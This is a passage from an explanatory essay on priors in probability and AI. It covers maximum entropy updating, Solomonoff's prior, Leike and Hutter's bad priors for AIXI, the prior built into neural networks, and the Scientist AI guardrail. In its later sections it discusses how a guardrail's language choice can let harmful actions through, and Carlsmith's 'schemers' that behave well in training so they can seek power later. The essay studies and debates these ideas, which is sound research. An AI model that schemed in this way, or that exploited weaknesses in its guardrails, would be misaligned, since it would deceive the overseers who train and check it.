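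The strategy also doesn't determine how far Lena's confidence should rise if the only requirement is that A should become more likely. Inverse relative entropy is smallest when A keeps its old probability, so a smaller increase always gives a smaller value, and no distribution that meets the requirement is the closest.

### Defences of a rise in Blue

*Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (Vasudevan, 2020) defends the MaxEnt answer of .533. On this account, Judy is being charitable to the officer by assuming that his report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. That assumption may suit a careful expert who has finished speaking, but it fits van Fraassen's story less well, because the radio failed while the officer was still talking.

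A defender of MaxEnt can also divide the map into many small squares of equal size and count every region made of these squares that includes three times as many from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. If all such regions count equally, a typical one covers half of Blue, 61% of Red Headquarters and 20% of Red Second Company. Blue makes up about 55% of that region, and its share approaches 2/3 as the ratio of Headquarters to Second Company squares grows without limit. So Blue rises, though not to exactly .533. This result depends on weighting the regions equally, which is a choice of prior, and Grove and Halpern's prior produced no rise.

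Luc Bovens argued in 2010 that Judy's probability for Red should change if the officer is certain. Eva and colleagues note that Bovens later retracted this analysis in a paper written with Ferreira.

Huisman (2014) argues in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* that the rational response to information like Judy's is generally a family of distributions rather than a single one, and extends this to every case in which people minimise relative entropy. This fits the three descriptions Judy might have given, since the odds alone don't rule any of them out. But if the family includes every distribution with odds of 3 to 1 within Red, the probability of Blue can be anything from 0 to 1, and Judy loses the even odds she began with. To keep a useful range, she has to assume something about what headquarters knows.

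### How people revise their beliefs

Van Fraassen's surveys were informal. In *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, Strößner and Hahn (2023) tested people without training in Bayesian methods. In one of their stories, Maria has gone on a boat trip or a bike trip, and her friend Pierre thinks the two are equally likely. He has an opinion about whether she will be back for dinner, whichever trip she chose. He then learns from tourist information that she will probably be back, or probably be late, if she is on a bike trip.

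Participants rated whether Pierre should revise his opinion about dinner and how likely he should now think it is that Maria will be back. Strößner and Hahn scored both five-point scales from −2 to 2. The first experiment included a reminder that Pierre considered a boat trip as likely as before and hadn't changed his view of what would happen after one. The second experiment left out the reminder.

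Strößner and Hahn use .9 as an example of the probability meant by "probably". The table shows what Pierre's final probability would then be if he keeps the probability of the bike trip at 1/2, and what it would be if he minimises relative entropy. The last two columns give the average ratings of how likely he should consider Maria's return.

| Pierre's first opinion | What he learns about a bike trip | Bike trip stays at 1/2 | Relative entropy | Rating with reminder | Rating without |
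|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back for dinner | Probably back | .90 | .90 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Late | Probably late | .10 | .10 | −0.68 | −0.95 |
| Late | Probably back | .50 | .22 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Back for dinner | Probably late | .50 | .78 | −0.04 | −0.23 |

The theories make different predictions in the last two rows. Someone who minimises relative entropy reduces the probability of a bike trip from .5 to about .15, because the news about it was so surprising, and mostly keeps their first opinion about dinner. The participants' ratings were instead near the midpoint or moved past it towards the new information, even when nobody had told them to keep the probability of a bike trip at 1/2.

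This evidence is indirect, because participants rated dinner and not the bike trip. The sample was also small and selected, because Strößner and Hahn excluded, as planned, anyone who failed more than two of eight reading checks. That left 57 of the 117 participants in the first experiment and 67 of the 101 in the second. Participants were less consistent when asked whether Pierre should change his mind. In the second experiment, they recommended some revision even when he had learned only what he already believed.

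Their later experiments, in *Learning from conditional probabilities* (Strößner and Hahn, 2024), use two kinds of problem. In one, probability theory alone determines the correct answer, so the experiments can directly test how well people reason. In the other, as in Judy's case, probability theory leaves several answers open, so people's responses show which further assumptions they find natural. Those responses can't prove that an assumption is rational, but they are relevant to the main objection to relative entropy here, which is that it violates a widely shared intuition. The Pierre study suggests that people outside philosophy share that intuition too.

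### Independent causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Daniel Hunter raised a similar objection about causes and effects. Suppose a plant dies half the time if it suffers both frost and aphids, and otherwise always survives. We know nothing about how common frost and aphids are. There are five possibilities: neither, frost alone, aphids alone, both with the plant dying, and both with the plant surviving. MaxEnt gives each a probability of 1/5.

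The probability of both frost and aphids is therefore .40. Frost and aphids each have a total probability of .60, so the probability of both would be .36 if they were independent. Learning that there are aphids raises the probability of frost from .60 to .67. Nothing in the evidence connects the two, and if nobody had mentioned the plant, MaxEnt would have made them independent, with a .25 probability of both occurring.

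This is the same mechanism that raises Blue. The prior makes all eight combinations of frost, aphids and the plant's fate equally likely. With both frost and aphids, the chance of death stays at 50%, so D is zero. In the other three cases the plant's survival becomes certain, so D is log 2, as it was for Red when the officer was certain. The update halves the weight of each of those three cases, leaving weights of 1, ½, ½ and ½, so the case with both causes has probability 1/2.5, or .40.

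The shift is harder to defend here than in Judy's story. The officer's odds might reflect something about where Judy is, but a fact about what frost and aphids do to plants gives us no reason to think either is more likely. The proposed repair is to apply causal knowledge first, maximising entropy over the causes alone before adding the effect. Each combination of causes then has a probability of .25, and for frost and aphids together this is divided equally between the plant dying and surviving. With a longer chain of causes, we would add each variable after the ones that cause it.

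This repair also keeps the probability of rain fixed when someone learns that rain will lead to the cancellation of a match. Vandenburgh (2021), in *Conditional learning through causal models*, applies a similar idea to conditionals in general. In this account, a person who hears a conditional first learns a causal model of how its two parts depend on each other. Günther and Trpin consider this promising but point out that Vandenburgh doesn't specify which model a person should learn from a given conditional. Causal order also doesn't settle Judy's problem, because the platoon's position determines both whose territory and which company area it is in, and neither causes the other.

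The repair applies only to information about how causes produce effects. Information about how often the effect occurs can be good evidence about the causes. If we learn that 20% of plants die, and frost and aphids together kill only half of the plants that suffer both, then 40% must have suffered both, and insisting on .25 would contradict the evidence. But MaxEnt gives .40 even without data on how many plants die.

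## Priors that favour short programs

Halpern and Koller's theorem implies that any method that gives definite probabilities without evidence depends on the choice of language. The makers of an AI system could still hope for a language so general that the remaining choices hardly matter. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind, which uses computer programs to describe hypotheses. It is the best-known designed prior for an ideal learner, meaning one with unlimited computing power.

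### Solomonoff's prior

The prior needs a *reference machine*, an abstract computer with its own programming language. The machine must be *universal*, which means that it can run a translation of any program written for any other computer. A program here is a string of bits that makes the machine print a hypothesis, in the form of a rule for predicting a sequence of observations. Solomonoff's prior gives a program of n bits the weight

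2^(−n),

which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1. A 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

Programs of equal length get equal weight, as the principle of indifference would suggest. The prior is also closely related to MaxEnt, and the Brandeis calculation shows how if we replace faces with programs and spots with bits. Suppose someone knows only that the expected length of the right program is L bits. The method of Lagrange multipliers then gives a program x of length ℓ(x) the probability

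p(x) = 2^(−bℓ(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the total 1 and b depends on L. Every extra bit divides the probability by the same factor, as in Solomonoff's prior, where b is 1.

The value of b is harder to justify. In a toy language with one program of each length, an expected length of 2 bits makes b equal to 1. An expected length of 3 bits makes it 0.58, so each extra bit reduces the probability by only a third. A universal machine has so many long programs that the expected length under Solomonoff's own weights is infinite. Any finite expected length L therefore gives a b above 1, and b approaches 1 as L grows. So MaxEnt yields the exponential form only if we accept a constraint on expected length, and a program's length depends on the machine.

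### The invariance theorem

The length of the shortest program that makes a machine U print x is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, written K_U(x). For any two universal machines U and V, the *invariance theorem* states that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V's language that runs on U. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. Swapping the machines proves the other half of the inequality. *Law without law* (2017) gives a version for sequences and notes a similar inequality for probabilities, where changing the machine multiplies or divides them by at most a constant factor.

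For a 10-kilobyte interpreter, which has about 80,000 bits, prior odds can differ by a factor of 2^80,000. Even a small constant can allow a large change in the probability of one hypothesis. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives the example of a machine that prints a favoured string when its input is 0, and otherwise reads a 1 followed by a program for a natural machine, which it runs. This machine is universal and needs at most one more bit than the natural machine to describe any string. Yet it gives the favoured string a probability of at least 1/2, however complicated that string is.

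Suppose two people watch a light that is either always on or goes on and off at random, with equal chances each time. On the first person's machine, "always on" takes a 10-bit program and "random" takes a 20-bit one. On the second person's machine, the lengths are reversed. The first person therefore starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 for "always on", and the second starts with the same odds against it. Their odds differ by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

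Each time they look and the light is on, the odds for "always on" double, which is one bit of evidence.

| Times they have seen the light on | Probability of "always on", first machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .999 | .001 |
| 10 | .999999 | .500 |
| 20 | above .999999 | .999 |
| 30 | above .999999 | .999999 |

The second person needs 20 bits of evidence to reach the first person's starting odds. The same evidence multiplies both people's odds equally, so they always differ by a factor of 2^20, but eventually both people are so confident that the difference has no practical effect.

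A similar guarantee covers every computable hypothesis. Solomonoff's method predicts by averaging over all hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the data is at least 2^(−n) times the probability given by any n-bit hypothesis. Its total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most n bits, however long the sequence. If the light really is always on, the choice of machine adds at most 20 bits to the second person's total loss. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also explains that if a computable process generates the data, the predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

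These results concern long sequences. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities can be as large as we like.

### Bad priors for an agent that acts

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its prior can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. People watching a light don't have this problem, because they see what it does next regardless of what they predicted.

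Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It has a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a course of action is a weighted average of its future rewards, with less weight on distant ones.

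The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever". It then adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior weight ε/2, for a small ε. The new prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

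If ε = .01, the agent begins 99% sure that leaving the left lever leads to hell. While it pulls that lever, the hell environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change that belief. Pulling the right lever has an expected value of at most 1% of the maximum reward. If the agent expects a reward of .1 from each pull of the left lever, it will pull that lever forever, even if the right one would give a reward of 1.

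The invariance theorem does not help here, because its constant is already small. Leike and Hutter calculate that the bad machine needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the ordinary one. In this case that is 7 bits. Someone watching the light would overcome this handicap after seeing it on seven times, but the agent never does, because it would have to pull the right lever to get the evidence.

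The same construction can make an agent predict badly when its actions are predictions. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the favoured policy gets every third bit right. The agent keeps to that policy and does worse than random guessing. But an agent that maximises only its next reward predicts well, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

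Leike and Hutter also build a prior under which every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so what the agent expects to see doesn't depend on what it does. They call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from acting at all.

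These results also undermine a proposed measure of machine intelligence, the average reward that a policy earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI. With a different one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, while a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

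The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss a different method, with which the agent eventually learns to act well on average, whichever machine defines the prior, but must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys it, so designers still depend on the prior for the riskiest actions.

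### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to settle which universal machine to use by weighting each one according to how often others emulate it. A universal machine fed random bits has some chance of starting to emulate another universal machine, which may then emulate a third. If this process settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each machine would be a natural weight for that machine. Contrived machines should be hard to emulate and so get little weight, and averaging over all the machines would give a prior that favoured none of them.

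Müller proved that no such stable pattern exists for the set of all universal machines. Restricting the set can produce one and remove some of the prior's dependence on the choice of machine, but somebody has to choose the restriction.

Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. The test also wouldn't exclude their own bad machine, which can run the ordinary machine's programs with a 7-bit interpreter. The interpreter the ordinary machine needs to run the bad machine's programs is also short if the favoured policy is as simple as "do nothing".

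### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2011) calls Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure" that makes the razor precise. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs and predicts well, so it might justify the razor.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's priors predict well because they favour short programs. The guarantees about prediction need only a positive weight for every hypothesis in the class. In the bound on logarithmic loss, for instance, any other positive weight could replace 2^(−n), and the extra loss would be at most minus the logarithm of that weight. The priors can also be written without mentioning short programs. Replacing the fair coin that generates programs with any of a wide range of other random processes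 gives the same class of priors.

Sterkenburg adds that any probability distribution corresponds to some code in which more probable items have shorter descriptions. Whatever a person's prior favours is therefore "simple" in some code. Advice to prefer simplicity gives no guidance until someone chooses the code.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, which makes the difficulty worse. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that two computable approximations of the prior need not converge on the same predictions. So the defence that practical systems approximate the prior conflicts with the defence that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Sterkenburg also observes that, for any computable method, some universal machine makes it count as an approximation.

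I find this criticism convincing as an objection to the claim that computability theory determines what simplicity is, but it leaves room for other defences of Occam's razor. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) defends it for regularization, which means accepting a slightly worse fit to the data in return for a simpler model. This argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple, but it depends on which models the person applying it chooses to consider.

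### The Scientist AI

Some AI safety researchers want to give AI systems an explicit prior over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known proposal, a system called Scientist AI that would have no goals. One part would generate causal theories that explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The system could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by blocking any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

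In the 2025 proposal, the prior probability of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it "in some chosen language". The proposal calls the choice of language an important question but doesn't settle it.

The choice of language matters most in the situation that the proposal uses to argue for averaging, where two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts that an action will be harmful. An ordinary neural network might arbitrarily settle on the theory that predicts no harm, whereas a Bayesian system keeps both. But if the theory that predicts harm needs 10 more bits than the other, the probability of harm is about .001, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the action. In a language that reverses the lengths, the probability is about .999 and the guardrail blocks it. More computing power won't resolve the disagreement, because each system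 would only calculate its own posterior more accurately. More data would help only if it distinguished the theories, and such data might come only from taking the action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal in much more detail. Theories are causal models of any length, written in a mixture of natural language, mathematics and code, and the suggested prior again favours short descriptions. A neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the posterior from a fixed dataset. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers.

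One part of their case, the accuracy argument, still holds when the language changes. It requires a language that can express at least one correct causal model, and any language that can express all computable models qualifies if one of those models is correct. As informative data accumulates, the choice of language should matter less for whatever the data can settle.

The safety argument is harder to assess. Its main theorem limits the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor to the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training favours them.

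The theorem holds for any prior, but the prior helps determine which Predictors count as dangerous. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of harm too far under the posterior it is trained to match. In the example of the two theories, a Predictor that lets the action through counts as safe in the first language and can count as dangerous in the second. Changing the language therefore leaves the proof valid but may undermine the assurance it gives about actual harm.

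Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is a separate question. They also exclude priors engineered to cause harm, but the language used to describe theories can affect the prior without any such engineering. They don't specify how to count the length of a theory, and if a system counted eight bits for each character, adding two letters to a description would divide its prior weight by 65,536.

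They describe the intended prior as broad and neutral, and expect the mechanisms needed for a difficult, harmful plan to occupy a small part of the space of models. But the size of that part depends on the prior. In the two-lever example, Leike and Hutter's universal prior gives 99% of its weight to a single contrived environment. A prior that measures description length in an ordinary mixture of English and code is unlikely to be that extreme by accident, but it could still favour often-discussed theories with short names over unfamiliar hazards that take a paragraph to explain.

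The formal definition of neutrality has the same limitation. Bengio and colleagues say it provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". A Predictor passes if its answers stay the same when we swap future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at random and the Predictor's forecasts influence each step. The definition stops the Predictor from steering the number towards a target on one side of zero, but only because the prior treats the two sides alike.

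### Judging a system by someone else's prior

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) instead judges an agent by the beliefs of its designer or of a third party. If designers choose a prior as a component of an agent, that prior is part of what we are evaluating, so we shouldn't use it to judge the agent. For the Scientist AI, this would mean asking whether an independent expert, with their own prior, expects harm from the actions that the guardrail allows. The expert's beliefs also depend on a language, but this check could reveal errors that come only from the system's language.

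The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a universal prior and hands control to a trusted human mentor when its uncertainty makes acting on its own plans risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks to zero, and that its own plans won't trigger any given low-complexity event before a mentor has done so. The second guarantee depends on the machine used to define complexity, because an event that is simple to describe on one machine may be complicated on another. Designers who used it would want to check that the disasters they want to prevent have short descriptions on their chosen machine.

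A guardrail could also keep a set of priors, one from each of several languages, and block an action if harm is too probable under any of them. This would block the action in the case of the two theories, but it would also lead to more refusals. If the set included every universal language, the guardrail would block every action that the data hadn't already proved safe, because the theory that the action ends in disaster always has a short description in some language.

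## The prior built into a neural network

Engineers who build a neural network set a prior over hypotheses implicitly, through their design choices, whereas the makers of the Scientist AI would have to write one down. A network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture determines how the weights combine, and before training, engineers draw the weights at random, often from a Gaussian distribution. Each setting of the weights defines a function, so the random draw gives each function a probability.

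A single artificial neuron shows how uneven these probabilities can be. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and is on when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 possible on/off functions. Without constraints, MaxEnt over these functions gives each a probability of 1/16. If we instead draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from a standard Gaussian, "always on" and "always off" each have a probability of .277. The function "on when exactly one input is 1" has a probability of zero, because no values of b, w₁ and w₂ produce it.

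Suppose we learn that the neuron is on for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The probability that it is also on for (1, 1) is 1/2 under the uniform prior over functions, because that prior makes the outputs for different inputs independent, like the tosses in the equally weighted sequences. Under the prior from random weights, the probability is .95. For the neuron to be off only at (1, 1), w₁ and w₂ must both be negative, each too small to turn it off alone but large enough together, and few draws meet that condition.

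### Mingard's seven-input networks

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) called the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes the *parameter-function map*. They argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that this bias is why large networks predict well on new data. But they couldn't change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might explain the good predictions.

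*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change a neural network's prior. Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). The networks had ten layers and used tanh, an S-shaped curve, to transform the signal at each layer. The researchers drew the weights 100 million times from a Gaussian whose standard deviation, σ, ranged from 1 to 8. They measured each function's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers compresses.

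With σ = 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that with σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But there were so many complicated functions that together they had most of the probability.

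A slightly weaker bias matters a lot. If probabilities fell as 2^(−0.8K) instead of 2^(−K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2^(0.2 × 80), or about 65,000, times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

For each target function, Mingard and colleagues then trained 1,000 randomly initialised networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training inputs, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly does no better than chance on the test inputs. The σ = 1 networks did much better than the σ = 8 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complicated ones. The σ = 1 networks also tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually learned more complicated ones.

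Raising σ also led to more errors on new images in larger networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. Adding layers to these tanh networks had a similar effect. By contrast, Thomas Fink announced a proof that depth strengthens the preference for simple outputs in an exactly solvable layered model, in his talk for the London Institute, *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026). The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on the other settings.

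Designers can therefore control part of a learned prior, though not always through the same setting. In networks that use ReLU, which passes positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, changing σ barely altered the bias. Sterkenburg's question about which code defines simplicity also applies here, because the complexity measure is computed from the 128 answers in a particular order. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. The bias helps only because the targets people care about tend to be simple by those measures. Every learner in the experiment would do equally badly on average across all 2^128 possible targets.

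### Whether training follows the prior

The distribution over random networks describes a trained network only if, among networks that fit the data, training favors the ones this distribution makes likely. One could condition this prior on the training data by "guess and check", drawing random weights until a network fits. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors. The stochastic version, SGD, uses a small batch of examples for each adjustment.

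Mingard and colleagues found that, to a first approximation, the two methods lead to similar functions in their small networks. Other tests have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check predicted worse than SGD, while Yang and colleagues (2026) found that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as carefully trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more.

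They therefore varied the amount of data in networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Guess and check would have taken far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy. The table gives results for the smallest network, which had about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that make no training errors.

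| Images | Training examples | Random (%) | Gradient descent (%) | SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data accumulates, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap in percentage points does shrink here, but partly because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. With 30 examples, a random network makes 1.7 times as many mistakes on the digits as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. These results show that the prior explains much of what training produces, but not that training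 converges on the prior.

Theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that guess and check predicts worse as the network gets wider, and that it can be inferior to gradient descent in this setting. It predicts better as the network gets deeper. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD as a fluid seeping through porous rock. In their account, SGD ends up near a Bayesian posterior modified to account for how hard some regions of weights are to reach.

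Two networks can also score equally well on a test but differ in ways that depend on how they were found. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that have learned modular (clock-face) arithmetic, some trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and others found by a procedure that samples weights by volume. Both kinds solved the original task. After further training in which they memorised some noisy examples, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test problems right, and the AdamW networks about 75%.

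Drawing random weights until some fit the data is infeasible for language models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, as one in 10^360,000,000. They think real training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, but they find it reasonable to make the weaker claim that training reaches separate regions of good weights in proportion to each region's probability under the initial distribution.

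### One function, many weights

The probability of a region of weights depends on the coordinates in which someone measures it, just as with the cubes. Take a network with one input x and two weights, w and v, which computes

f(x) = v · max(0, wx).

A network with a single ReLU unit, input weight w and output weight v computes v·max(0, wx). With w = 1 and v = 1, it returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It computes the same function with w = 10 and v = 0.1, because the factors of 10 and 0.1 cancel. But the sum of the squared weights is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. A standard Gaussian prior has a density proportional to e^(−(w² + v²)/2), which is about 2 × 10^21 times as high at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1).

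Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, treats the weight settings (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) differently even though both give the same function. Its penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it pushes the network from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1).

Despite this, a prior over the weights gives a definite prior over *functions*, because we can add up the probability of all the weights that compute a given range of functions. But the prior over functions depends on which quantities we choose to give a Gaussian. In this network the size of the slope is |wv|. If w and v are independent standard Gaussians, the probability that this size is below 0.1 is 0.22. If we instead describe the same network by its slope alone and give the slope a standard Gaussian, the probability is 0.08. The average squared slope is 1 in both cases.

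However, engineers draw a network's initial weights from a specific distribution, whereas Bertrand didn't specify how to draw the chord. Each function therefore comes up with a definite frequency, as the chords did when straws were tossed at a circle. Changing coordinates doesn't alter these frequencies if the density is transformed correctly. But they aren't necessarily the degrees of belief an ignorant person should have, and training may not preserve them.

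### The dispute over flat minima

The same two weights appeared in an older argument about why networks generalise. A *minimum* is a setting of the weights at which no small change reduces the loss. Researchers call it flat if small changes hardly increase the loss and sharp if they increase it quickly. Many suspected that networks at flat minima predict better on new data, partly because flat minima take up more of the space of weights.

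Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that most measures of flatness depend on how the weights happen to be scaled. Suppose the two-weight network should output 1 when x is 1, and its loss is ½(wv − 1)². Any positive pair with wv = 1 is a minimum. Differentiating twice shows that the greatest curvature there is

w² + v².

The sharpness of the minimum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Rescaling further, to (1,000, 0.001), makes the minimum about 500,000 times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), but the network's predictions stay the same. Sharpness can't by itself explain why a network predicts well, because it can change this much without affecting any prediction.

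Kristiadi and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that apparent inconsistencies of this sort come from transforming some quantities but not others. Suppose we rescale the weights to w′ = w/10 and v′ = 10v. The point (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1), and the curvature there appears to be 2 if we keep the old formula for distance. But that formula changes with the coordinates, so the squared length of a small step, dw² + dv², becomes 100dw′² + 0.01dv′². If we measure curvature using the new formula, we get 100.01 again.

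This answers the worry about renaming, but the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates, and one is still sharper than the other under ordinary distance. To treat them alike, we have to choose a distance that reflects what the network does. If we measure a step by how much it changes the output, both minima have a curvature of 1 in the only direction that affects the output. As with the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, we still have to give a reason for choosing that distance.

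Scherlis and Belrose do something similar when they estimate volumes. They define a region as the set of networks whose outputs are close to a trained network's, as measured by relative entropy. They measure its volume under the distribution used to initialize the weights, because some regions have infinite volume under a uniform measure. This happens, for example, when a weight never affects the output and can therefore take any value.

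### Counting the goals that training could produce

AI safety researchers have argued about a much larger version of the same question, namely what goals training will give a powerful AI system. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether a system might behave well during training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a system a *schemer* and puts the probability at about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce one when used to train a system that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its situation.

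Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting training to produce schemers. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, because each would give it a reason to behave well until it had more power. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, and other things being equal we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which is that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids them.

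Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would have ruled out the success of neural networks. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 training problems correctly. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet the network learned to add.

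Networks can also learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but little better than chance on new ones, and their weights were often close to those of networks that worked well.

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone lists three kinds of system: those that want to be helpful, those that want reward and those that scheme. Indifference gives scheming a probability of 1/3. If they split schemers by their ultimate goals and can think of 1,000, the probability becomes 1,000/1,002, or about .998. The same problem arose when "colourful" was split into many colours. Neither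 list of systems contains any information about training.

Belrose and Pope also consider a narrower version of the principle, due to the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI system stored its goal in a separate slot and had a general engine for pursuing any goal placed there, one might apply indifference to the slot's possible contents. They doubt that training would produce such a design, because specialising is usually more efficient for a network. Huemer's principle might instead apply to the weights, which determine both the system's goals and its behaviour.

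*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explicitly makes the comparison with Bertrand's chords. A critic answers that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author replies that this just counts spaces instead of goals, and gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs, because it didn't pick sequences at random.

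### Counting programs instead of goals

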